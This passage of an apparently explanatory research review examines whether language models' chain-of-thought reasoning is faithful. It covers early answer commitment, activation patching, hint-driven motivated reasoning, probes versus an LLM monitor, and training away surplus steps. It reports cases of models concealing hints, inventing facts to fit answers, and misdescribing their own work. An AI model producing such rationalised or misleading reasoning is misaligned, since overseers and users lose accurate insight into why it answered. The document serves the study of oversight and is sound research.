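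To test whether the text after the boundary affected the answer, the researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning about competition maths problems, adding or subtracting up to 5. When they kept only the text up to the boundary and changed 20% of its numbers, the model gave its original answer 61% of the time. When they kept the full text and changed 20% of the numbers after the boundary, the model gave its original answer 95% of the time. With half of the numbers changed, these figures fell to 27% and 72%.

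The text before the boundary matters more, but corrupting the later text still changed 28% of the answers, even though the model could read the intact reasoning before it. So the model will keep its answer if stopped at the boundary, but the text that follows can still change it.

We also can't tell from these results how common early answers are. The researchers kept only chains of thought where the model's forced answer was wrong without reasoning and its confidence in the correct answer rose by at least 0.5. So reasoning had helped a good deal on every question in the sample. Even on these questions, the models often kept writing long after they had settled on an answer.

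Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They corrupted one step at a time, removed everything after it, and measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct answer over its closest rival. Corruption usually did the most damage 70% to 85% of the way through the reasoning. This is later than most of the boundaries described above, but the two methods locate different things. A model's confidence could jump early even if a mistake just before it answers would do the most harm.

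Ye and colleagues also found a case where the reasoning seemed to hinder the model. On a set of logic problems, Gemma 2 9B was 99% accurate, and corrupting its reasoning increased its preference for the correct answer by about half. They describe the reasoning as a rationalisation, but the result shows only that the model didn't need it to answer correctly. It doesn't show what the model based its answer on.

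### A stricter definition of when the answer settles

Confidence can rise and then fall again, so a definition of commitment should say what happens afterwards. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, define it for questions with a fixed set of answers. At each token, they compute how likely the model is to continue with each of the possible answers. For a yes/no question, they take the difference between the log-probabilities:

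δ = log P(yes) − log P(no)

A positive δ favours "yes" and a negative δ favours "no". The model commits at the first token where δ favours its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88%) and never favours the other answer afterwards. The lead is the number of tokens between this point and the first token at which a reader could tell the answer.

Suppose a model answers "yes" at token 8, after the following invented values.

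| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ | 0.5 | 2.4 | −0.3 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 2.8 |

Token 2 passes the threshold but doesn't count, because the model favours "no" at token 3. The model commits at token 5, so the lead is 3 tokens. We can only identify token 5 as the commitment point afterwards, because δ could still have changed sign again.

Zhang and colleagues applied the definition to Qwen3-4B on simple arithmetic questions. When asked whether the sum of four numbers was even, the model gave its answer after 43 tokens on average and committed to it 17 tokens earlier, after writing more than half of the response. When asked whether one sum was larger than another, it answered after about 37 tokens and committed 31 tokens earlier, about six tokens into the response.

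This difference makes sense, because a rough estimate of two sums is often enough to compare them but doesn't show whether a sum is even. The model answered only 84% of the comparisons correctly, and in eight of the cases it got wrong, it had committed early to the wrong answer, with an average lead of about 19 tokens.

The measurement depends on the wording of the possible answers, and the model always chose its most likely next token. For our question, it also matters that committing before the answer appears isn't the same as committing before the reasoning starts, as the even-sum task shows. When the researchers steered δ directly, they could shift its value but couldn't reliably flip the answer the model went on to write.

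### Moving activations from the reasoning into a direct answer

All the methods so far remove something from the reasoning. Researchers can also add part of the reasoning to a run where the model answers directly, to see what that run was missing. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) did this with activation patching on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They saved the activations at every token of the reasoning. They then gave the model the same question, told it to give only the answer, and replaced the activation at the last prompt token with a saved one from the same layer.

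Llama 3.1 8B solved 8.7% of the problems directly and 84.6% with reasoning. For 99.5% of them, at least one patch led to the correct answer, even though the reasoning had often failed on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that the activations can contain enough information to solve a problem even when the reasoning ends in a wrong answer.

The 99.5% figure is less impressive than it looks because the researchers tried nearly 3,000 patches per problem. Llama writes about 180 tokens per problem, and they patched about half of its 32 layers. At any one layer, only 18% to 33% of the patches succeeded. As a control, they replaced the saved vectors in the successful patches with random ones of the same length. The model still gave the correct answer in 20.7% of these cases, so some successes don't depend on what the vector contains.

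The model also kept generating text after the patch, and often wrote out its reasoning even though it was told not to. Vectors from verbs led to the correct answer 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for vectors from the numbers being added or multiplied. Vectors from the first quarter of the reasoning also worked better than those from the last quarter (33.6% against 22.0%). If the patches carried the answer, we might expect the later vectors to work better, because the model has usually worked out more of the answer by then. Many patches may instead have worked by getting the model to reason through the problem as usual.

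A follow-up from November 2026, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, gives some evidence across 25 tasks that a general push to reason isn't enough. For each question, the researchers averaged the vectors whose patches had led to the correct answer and subtracted half the average of those that had failed. They then turned the last prompt token's activations to point in the resulting direction and let the model answer.

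| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
| With reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, with the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, with the task's average direction | 46% | 50% |

With each question's own direction, the models did better than with their usual reasoning and wrote only 19 tokens on average, about a tenth as many. The average direction for a task didn't help, so the information in the successful directions is specific to the question.

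This doesn't mean that the models had the answers before they reasoned, because the researchers needed each model's full reasoning and the correct answer to build each direction. On a true-or-false question, choosing the vectors that lead to "true" when "true" is correct could produce a direction that just means "true". In line with this, pointing the activations towards the average of the failed vectors cut accuracy to 9% for Llama and 16% for Qwen, far below guessing on many of the tasks.

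On maths problems, the directions seem to do something else, because the models still wrote out short calculations. The researchers also trained a model to predict a question's direction from the direct prompt alone, but its predictions didn't improve accuracy. The activations before the reasoning didn't contain what was needed in a form this predictor could use.

In the study's baseline results, the effect of reasoning on accuracy varied by task. On multistep arithmetic, reasoning raised Llama's accuracy from almost 0% to 66% and Qwen's from 2% to 89%. On sports questions, it raised each model's accuracy by about five points. When the models had to recommend a film similar to four others, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 10 points and Qwen's by 6.

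### How readable early answers and useful reasoning coexist

A probe can predict most of a model's final answers before the model reasons, even on a task where reasoning makes the model noticeably more accurate. As an example with invented counts, suppose we record a model's answers to 1,000 yes/no questions before and after reasoning.

| | Final answer right | Final answer wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
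| **Early answer right** | 700 | 20 | 720 |
| **Early answer wrong** | 120 | 160 | 280 |
| **Total** | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

On a yes/no question, two wrong answers must be the same, so the early and final answers agree on the 700 questions where both are right and the 160 where both are wrong, or 860 of 1,000. A probe that read the early answer perfectly would predict the final answer with 86% accuracy, even though reasoning corrects 120 of the model's 280 early errors and raises its accuracy from 72% to 82%.

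Two simple formulas explain this:

share of answers changed = share corrected + share spoiled

gain in accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled

Here, reasoning corrects 12% of the answers and turns 2% from right to wrong, so it changes 14% of them and raises accuracy by 10 points. If it corrected 15% and turned 14% from right to wrong, it would change 29% of the answers but raise accuracy by only one point, similar to the result on LogiQA. When a question has more than two options, the model can also switch from one wrong answer to another, which doesn't affect accuracy. Many of the changes in the forecasting study seem to have been of this kind.

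The studies also draw their questions from different parts of the table. Cox and colleagues tested only questions that the model answered correctly after reasoning. The example has 820 such questions, and 120 of them would flip if the dots brought back the early answer. That 15% flip rate is within the range they found for most models and tasks, even though reasoning corrects 43% of the early errors in the example. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* covers only cases like the 120 that reasoning corrected, which are the cases where reasoning is most useful. The 4% correction rate from Sarfati and colleagues applies to questions that the model got wrong before reasoning, like the 280 in the second row.

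Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by reporting all four counts for the same questions. They would also need several reasoned answers to each question to estimate how many of the changes would have happened anyway if the model had reasoned a second time.

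## Deciding whether the written reasoning is a rationalisation

To call a model's written reasoning a rationalisation, we need evidence for three conditions:

- The model settled on the answer before it wrote the reasoning.
- The answer reached the output by a route other than the text.
- The text presents its reasons as the ground for the answer.

Nearly every chain of thought meets the last condition, because it ends with something like "therefore, the best answer is (B)". But calling the reasoning a rationalisation also implies that it misstates how the model reached its answer. A model that writes out the same steps it took before the colon can meet all three conditions and still explain its answer correctly. So we also need to know what the answer was based on.

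| Condition | Evidence that bears on it | What a probe at the end of the prompt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Settled before the reasoning | The model gives the same answer after many different chains of thought | The answer is likely, but reasoning may still change it |
| Reached the output by another route | Editing the activations at the colon changes the answer while the text stays fixed | Nothing direct, because a readable answer may have no effect |
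| Text falsely presents itself as the ground | Something that the text never mentions, such as a hint, changes the answer | Nothing direct, because many different grounds could produce the same score |

Being able to decode the answer early is therefore not enough on its own to fully meet any of the conditions. The best evidence of rationalisation comes from experiments where the researchers know or can work out what is influencing the answer.

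### Where the charge is best supported

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that language models' explanations left out a bias that had influenced their answers. The researchers had deliberately put the bias in the prompts, so they knew one influence on the answers and could check whether the explanations mentioned it.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, looked for the same failure without adding anything to the prompts to bias the answer. They gave models from six developers 4,834 pairs of questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Exactly one question in each pair has the answer "yes", so a model that gives the same answer to both contradicts itself.

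One pair of questions was about which of two Indian films came out later, *Taal* or *Puratchikkaaran*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, said *Taal* was later in all 25 replies to the first version. Asked whether *Puratchikkaaran* was later, it said "yes" in 23 of 25. It always dated *Taal* correctly to 1999, but it dated *Puratchikkaaran* before 1999 when answering the first version and after 1999 when answering the second. The model didn't know the film's real date, and gave years from 1987 to 2013 when the researchers asked for it directly. If it had guessed a date without regard to the question, "yes" to one version should have been about as common as "no" to the other.

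The researchers counted a pair of questions as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two differed by at least 50 percentage points. The model also had to lean towards "yes" or "no" across the whole group of similar questions, and it had to be less accurate on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. By this standard, 13.49% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% (two pairs) for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short reasoning budget. Earlier versions of the paper gave rates of 3.2% to 19.6%, which fell when the researchers removed more of the ambiguous questions.

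Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established the direction of causation. The model may lean towards "yes" and then invent a date to fit. Or the wording "Was *Puratchikkaaran* released later?" may make the model more likely to produce a late date, from which it then derives its answer. In that case, the written reasoning would be biased, but it would still give the real basis for the answer.

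Two results favour the first explanation. For the median model, 18% of unfaithful pairs used the same facts but different arguments, so a difference in recall can't explain these pairs. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash compared the latitudes of a river in India and a salt flat in Argentina when this supported "no". When the question was reversed, it often argued that "south of" has no real meaning for places on different continents, and answered "no" again.

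The researchers also trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations to predict how often the model answers "yes" to each group of questions. The best probe, which used activations at a colon before the reasoning, explained 67% of the variation. This shows that the model's tendency to answer "yes" can be partly read before it reasons. But all the questions in a group have similar wording and the same label, so a probe could succeed by identifying the group unless researchers test it on groups left out of its training.

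### A calculation that runs backwards

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how a suggested answer gets into the reasoning of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024. They approximated the model with a network of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts, and mapped how the features influence one another.

Haiku was given a problem that required it to find cos(23423) and multiply the result by 5, and was told that a person had worked the answer out by hand and got 4. Haiku can't compute this cosine directly. It gave the value as 0.8, and the map of its computation shows that it got this number by dividing the 4 in the hint by the 5 it was about to multiply by.

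The output alone couldn't have revealed whether the reasoning was a rationalisation, because if the angle is in radians, the true cosine is about 0.76, which rounds to the 0.8 the model wrote. But when the researchers suppressed the features for "4", "5" and "divide by 5", the model moved away from 0.8. When they suggested a different final answer, the model wrote reasoning that ended at that answer.

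The same model behaved differently on a problem it could solve. When asked for the square root of 0.64, it correctly computed the square root of 64 whatever answer the researchers suggested, although it sometimes second-guessed itself along the way.

The cosine example is the clearest case of rationalisation in this literature, yet the model may well have used its written reasoning to get the answer, by multiplying the 0.8 it had written by 5. This suggests that it is too strict to require the answer to bypass the text. The 0.8 was only the hint in another form, so the calculation could not have led to any other answer. That seems to matter more than whether the model used its own text.

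Lindsey and colleagues acknowledge that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the examples they present are the successes. In this case they also had a clear guess about what they would find, which an auditor often won't have. Their map doesn't show why the model attended to the hint.

### Predicting rationalisation before the model writes it

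Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, asked whether a probe could detect this kind of reasoning before it starts. They gave multiple-choice questions to Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, first without a hint and then with a hint towards each option in turn. They labelled every hinted reply by comparing it with the model's answer to the plain question. If a model answers (A) without a hint, the labels work like this:

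| Hint | Answer with the hint | Label |
|---|---|---|
| (A) | (A) | Aligned |
| (B) | (B) | Motivated |
| (C) | (A) | Resistant |

The researchers used three kinds of hint: an expert's opinion, a tag in the prompt that marked the correct choice, and a planted earlier reply, attributed to the model, that named an option. The planted reply swayed the models most and the tag swayed them least. Models followed the hints much more often on common-sense questions than on algebra problems, where they resisted most often.

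The researchers wanted cases where the text conceals the influence, so they excluded replies containing the words "hint", "expert" or "metadata". They didn't apply this filter to the planted replies, which contain no such cue.

They then compared a probe with a monitor. The monitor, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-nano, received the prompt, the full reasoning, the final answer and a description of the hint. The probe and the monitor each had to separate motivated replies from aligned ones. This is the difficult distinction, because the final answer matches the hint in both kinds of reply.

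The probe, which read only the activations before the first word of reasoning, did about as well as the monitor. A second probe, at the end of the reasoning, did clearly better than the monitor for Qwen and Gemma but only slightly better for Llama. In one example, Qwen switched from (A) to (B) after a tag marked (B) as correct, and argued for (B) without mentioning the tag. The monitor missed this rationalisation, while the later probe gave it a score of 0.954.

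Before the model reasons, an overseer doesn't know whether it will follow the hint, so Mirtaheri and Belkin also trained probes to distinguish motivated replies from all others, including resistant ones. The AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and kinds of hint. These scores are well above chance, but a probe at the lower end would rank a motivated reply below another reply about a third of the time.

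The labels seem fairly sound, although each rests on a single pair of replies and any change to a prompt might change an answer by accident. If the switches were accidental, about two-thirds of those on a four-option question would land on an option the hint didn't name, but the models rarely switched to such an option. The "aligned" label is weaker because it shows only that the model would have given the same answer without the hint, not that it ignored the hint.

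It is less clear what the early probe detects. If a model already favours (A), a hint towards (B) conflicts with its early answer, and a probe could do well by detecting this conflict and how confident the model is. It might also detect whether the hint is correct, since the early answers of a model that is usually right will mostly match correct hints. To separate these explanations, researchers could train the same kind of probe on another model's activations for the same prompts.

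Unlike linear probes, these probes also do more than take a weighted sum. They compare each vector with the training examples and learn which directions matter for the comparison. Their advantage over linear probes is largest before the reasoning starts, so some of the early signal may come from the probe's own computation. GPT-5-nano is a modest baseline, and a stronger monitor might well do better.

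Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to track which option the hint had named. For Qwen on MMLU with an expert's hint, a probe at layer 20 identified that option with 99% accuracy at the start of the reasoning, close to the 25% expected by chance in the middle, and 95% at the end. It looks as if the model returns to the hint shortly before answering. The late rise does not seem to reflect only the letter the model is about to write, which is often the hinted one, because for Qwen and Gemma the hint was also readable at the end when the model chose a different option.

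This is consistent with the idea that the hint can bypass the written reasoning, but doesn't prove it. The probe finds the hint even in models that resist it, so finding the hint doesn't show that it influenced the answer. The hint could also have biased the reasoning a little at each step, so an early prediction doesn't mean that the model had already settled on the hinted option.

### How often the text lags behind the answer

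*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Fujitsu, measures a related mismatch in nine models on seven benchmarks. The models' internal arrival at the answer coincided with its arrival in the written reasoning on 61.9% of steps, though this figure is not the share of reasoning that is honest.

They divided each chain of thought into steps and made two yes/no judgements after each one. The internal judgement was whether the logit lens gave the correct answer a probability above 0.3. The written judgement was whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The score is the share of steps on which the two judgements agree. For example, if they agree on five of ten steps, the score is 50%.

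| Steps | 1–2 | 3–7 | 8–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer readable internally | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correct answer in the text | No | No | Yes |
| Agreement | Yes | No | Yes |

A high score doesn't always mean that the text tracks the model's progress towards an answer. If a model gets a question wrong and the correct answer never appears in the text or the activations, the two judgements agree on every step. The researchers break the scores down by whether the model was right, which helps. A low score is ambiguous too, because the correct answer can appear in the text before it appears in the activations. For example, a model that lists the options will mention the correct one before choosing an answer.

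The scores varied widely between benchmarks. Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.4% on a set of logic problems, while Qwen2.5-32B scored 4.4% on ProsQA, a planning task.

The researchers then sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. In the most common type, which made up 58.0% of the mismatches, the internal probability barely changed. The researchers call these steps "confabulated" and interpret them as text the model wrote after settling on the answer. But the probability can also stay flat by remaining below 0.3 after the text has mentioned the answer. The researchers' checks suggest that the logit lens misses some answers that another method can read, which would produce such cases. They also report that in 85% of the confabulated steps, the model had not locked onto the answer at least two steps before the text stated it. So the model may not have settled on the answer early in some of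 the steps labelled confabulated.

Experiments that edit the text give better evidence that many of these steps are unnecessary. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps gave accuracy 7.8 percentage points higher than cutting it off at a random step. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more.

Unnecessary text need not be a rationalisation, though, because the measure shows when the answer appears, not whether the reasons given for it are true. In the same study, reasoning tended to improve accuracy most where the two judgements agreed least, although this trend depends heavily on ProsQA. If the text raises accuracy, at least some of it must do more than justify an answer that the model already had.

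### Why an early answer can be legitimate

nostalgebraist (2024) argues in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that researchers read too much into these findings. On an easy question, the reasoning and the answer may both be reports of what the model worked out in its first pass through the prompt.

The essay also questions experiments that tamper with the reasoning. Suppose someone took control of your voice, made you say "Everyone in France speaks Italian, so the main language of Paris is...", and then let you choose the last word. Answering "French" would be truthful even though it contradicts what you were made to say. A model that keeps a confident early answer after a flawed derivation may be acting just as sensibly, yet some tests would count this as unfaithful.

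This is a good objection to treating every failure to follow the text as a fault. It applies less well to reasoning that the model wrote itself, because nobody inserted false statements into it. The objection also doesn't settle whether the text matches the early computation. They could match on the question about Paris, but they clearly didn't in Haiku's calculation.

Reasoning towards an answer one already has can also be a real check. A student who suspects that x = 3 solves an equation can substitute 3 and see whether the two sides are equal. The check is real if the student would give up the answer if the two sides differ. DeepSeek-R1 dropped its early answer partway through the Python question, so its reasoning was a real check. On the cosine question, Haiku chose the intermediate value to reach the answer it already had, so its work did not check that answer.

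*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) reports that unfaithful reasoning was more likely on questions where models' initial beliefs were weak. When their beliefs were strong, models mostly gave the same answer with and without reasoning. The *Puratchikkaaran* example fits this pattern, since the model had no idea when the film came out. If the pattern holds generally, a high probe score could be mild evidence that the written reasoning is faithful.

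Omitting a reason is also different from giving a false one. An expert's hint might lead a model to look harder for arguments for (B) and find a convincing one. Its text would then omit the hint but give an argument that helped produce the answer. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the usual hint test wrongly counts such incompleteness as unfaithfulness. Many of the chains of thought that the test flagged counted as faithful on other measures, including more than half in some models. But those measures have weaknesses too, and an auditor may still care about the omission. For example, if a hint decides a medical diagnosis, a list of true symptoms doesn't adequately explain it.

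### Is "I need to recall the term" a false statement?

In the example from Boppana and colleagues, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term "New World Order" when a probe already gave one option a probability of over 90%. This may look like a lie, or at least a false statement.

The 90% is the probe's confidence about which letter R1 will choose, and it doesn't measure what R1 had available when it wrote the sentence. The activations could favour option (B) because its wording fits the term, even if R1 had not yet retrieved the definition in a form it could write down. In that case, "I need to recall the term" would be a fair description of what R1 had to do next.

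The sentence may also be a habitual opening rather than a report of the model's state. In Quanta Magazine, the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares such text to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the words barely matter. If R1 opens with this sentence whether or not its answer is already readable, the sentence carries no information about R1's confidence. A reader who infers from it that the model is still undecided will be wrong because they have treated a habit as a report.

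We could test whether R1's expressions of doubt carry information by counting how often they appear at high and low probe confidence. R1 reconsidered less often when the probe was confident throughout, so at least some of them do.

Arcuschin and colleagues report a clearer case of a false statement. They asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find every n for which a certain equation has positive whole-number solutions. It tried one set of numbers for n = 2, which didn't work, and then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for n ≥ 2. Its final answer was correct, but its text contains no such examination. Claude misdescribed the support for its answer, and this is much closer to rationalisation than R1's sentence about recall, which is at most misleading about when the answer became available.

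Training did little to encourage either model to do better. Boppana and colleagues point out that developers mainly reward reasoning models for correct final answers. This tends to keep the text relevant and broadly accurate, because irrelevant or false steps can lead to wrong answers, but it does little to make a model brief or have it disclose that it is already confident. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, similarly told Quanta that reinforcement learning probably doesn't encourage faithful chains of thought. A model can therefore write pages of unnecessary reasoning even if nothing in its training favoured deception. Boppana and colleagues concede that their account explains this extra text better than it explains the biased answers that Turpin and colleagues found.

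### What this means for people who audit models

Many people treat chains of thought as explanations. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that used chain-of-thought reasoning also presented it as a way to interpret the model. The figure was 16 of 42 for papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 for papers on autonomous systems.

Arcuschin and colleagues advise using written reasoning to discount answers rather than to certify them, which seems right. A false fact or an invalid step in the text gives an auditor good reason to distrust the conclusion, but flawless text shows only that a good argument for the answer exists, not that the model relied on it.

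Auditors can learn more by changing the question than by rereading the answer. They can reverse a comparison, remove a hint or swap a detail that shouldn't matter, such as a patient's name, and check whether the conclusion changes when it shouldn't. This test doesn't require access to activations, and it would have exposed the contradiction about the two films, which neither chain of thought reveals on its own. It only works for influences the auditor thinks to vary, though. Probes like Mirtaheri and Belkin's might flag cases worth testing this way, but nobody has shown that they work for influences other than planted hints.

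Quanta reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish the raw chains of thought of their reasoning models, so a user who reads a summary is judging text that may differ from what the model wrote.

The written reasoning can still be useful for oversight. *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), by the evaluation group METR, examines whether chains of thought contain enough information for developers to monitor their models, and its experiments suggest that they might. A dangerous task that takes many steps may force a model to write some of them down, as two-step sums do on a much smaller scale. Rationalisation is a greater worry for judgements that a model can make in a single pass, such as whether a job applicant seems suitable.

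### Training the surplus steps away

If much of the text comes after the model has its answer, developers could try to train models to stop sooner. *Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) did this with a method called ProFIL. It used forced answering to find the first step at which a model's answer was correct, labelled every later step as surplus, and trained a probe on the activations to recognise those steps. During reinforcement learning, a response received no reward if its average probe score was too high, even if its answer was correct. The probe read the activations of a frozen copy of the original model, so the model in training couldn't lower its score just by changing its own activations.

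On competitive programming problems, the probe flagged 7.6% of responses, down from 26.7%. GPT-4.1, which judged the text without access to the probe's scores, rated 73% of the responses as faithful, up from 49%. A simple length penalty made the reasoning shorter but raised the flagged share to 37.4%, so shorter reasoning alone doesn't explain the improvement.

The headline range of 11% to 100% makes the other results look more impressive than they are. The 100% reduction was on school maths problems, where the flagged responses fell from three out of 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, they fell from eight to four. On tool-calling tasks, the surplus share fell only from 52.7% to 46.8%.

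The effect on accuracy is also uncertain. On the programming problems, the highest score during training rose from 30% to 37%, but the final model solved 18.3% of the test problems, compared with 21.4% for ordinary training. The difference is four problems out of 131, with one training run for each method, so it could easily be chance. A real loss is still possible, because the method treats any check that follows a correct answer as surplus, and a model that learns to skip such checks may also skip them when its answer is wrong. Parekh and Goyal note that the method doesn't penalise corrections made before the first correct answer, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

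They say they target only the timing of the text. Whether the written steps support the answer and whether they caused it are separate questions. A model could pass the filter with a short chain of thought that invents a fact to reach the right answer, because the filter penalises only text written after the model reaches the answer.
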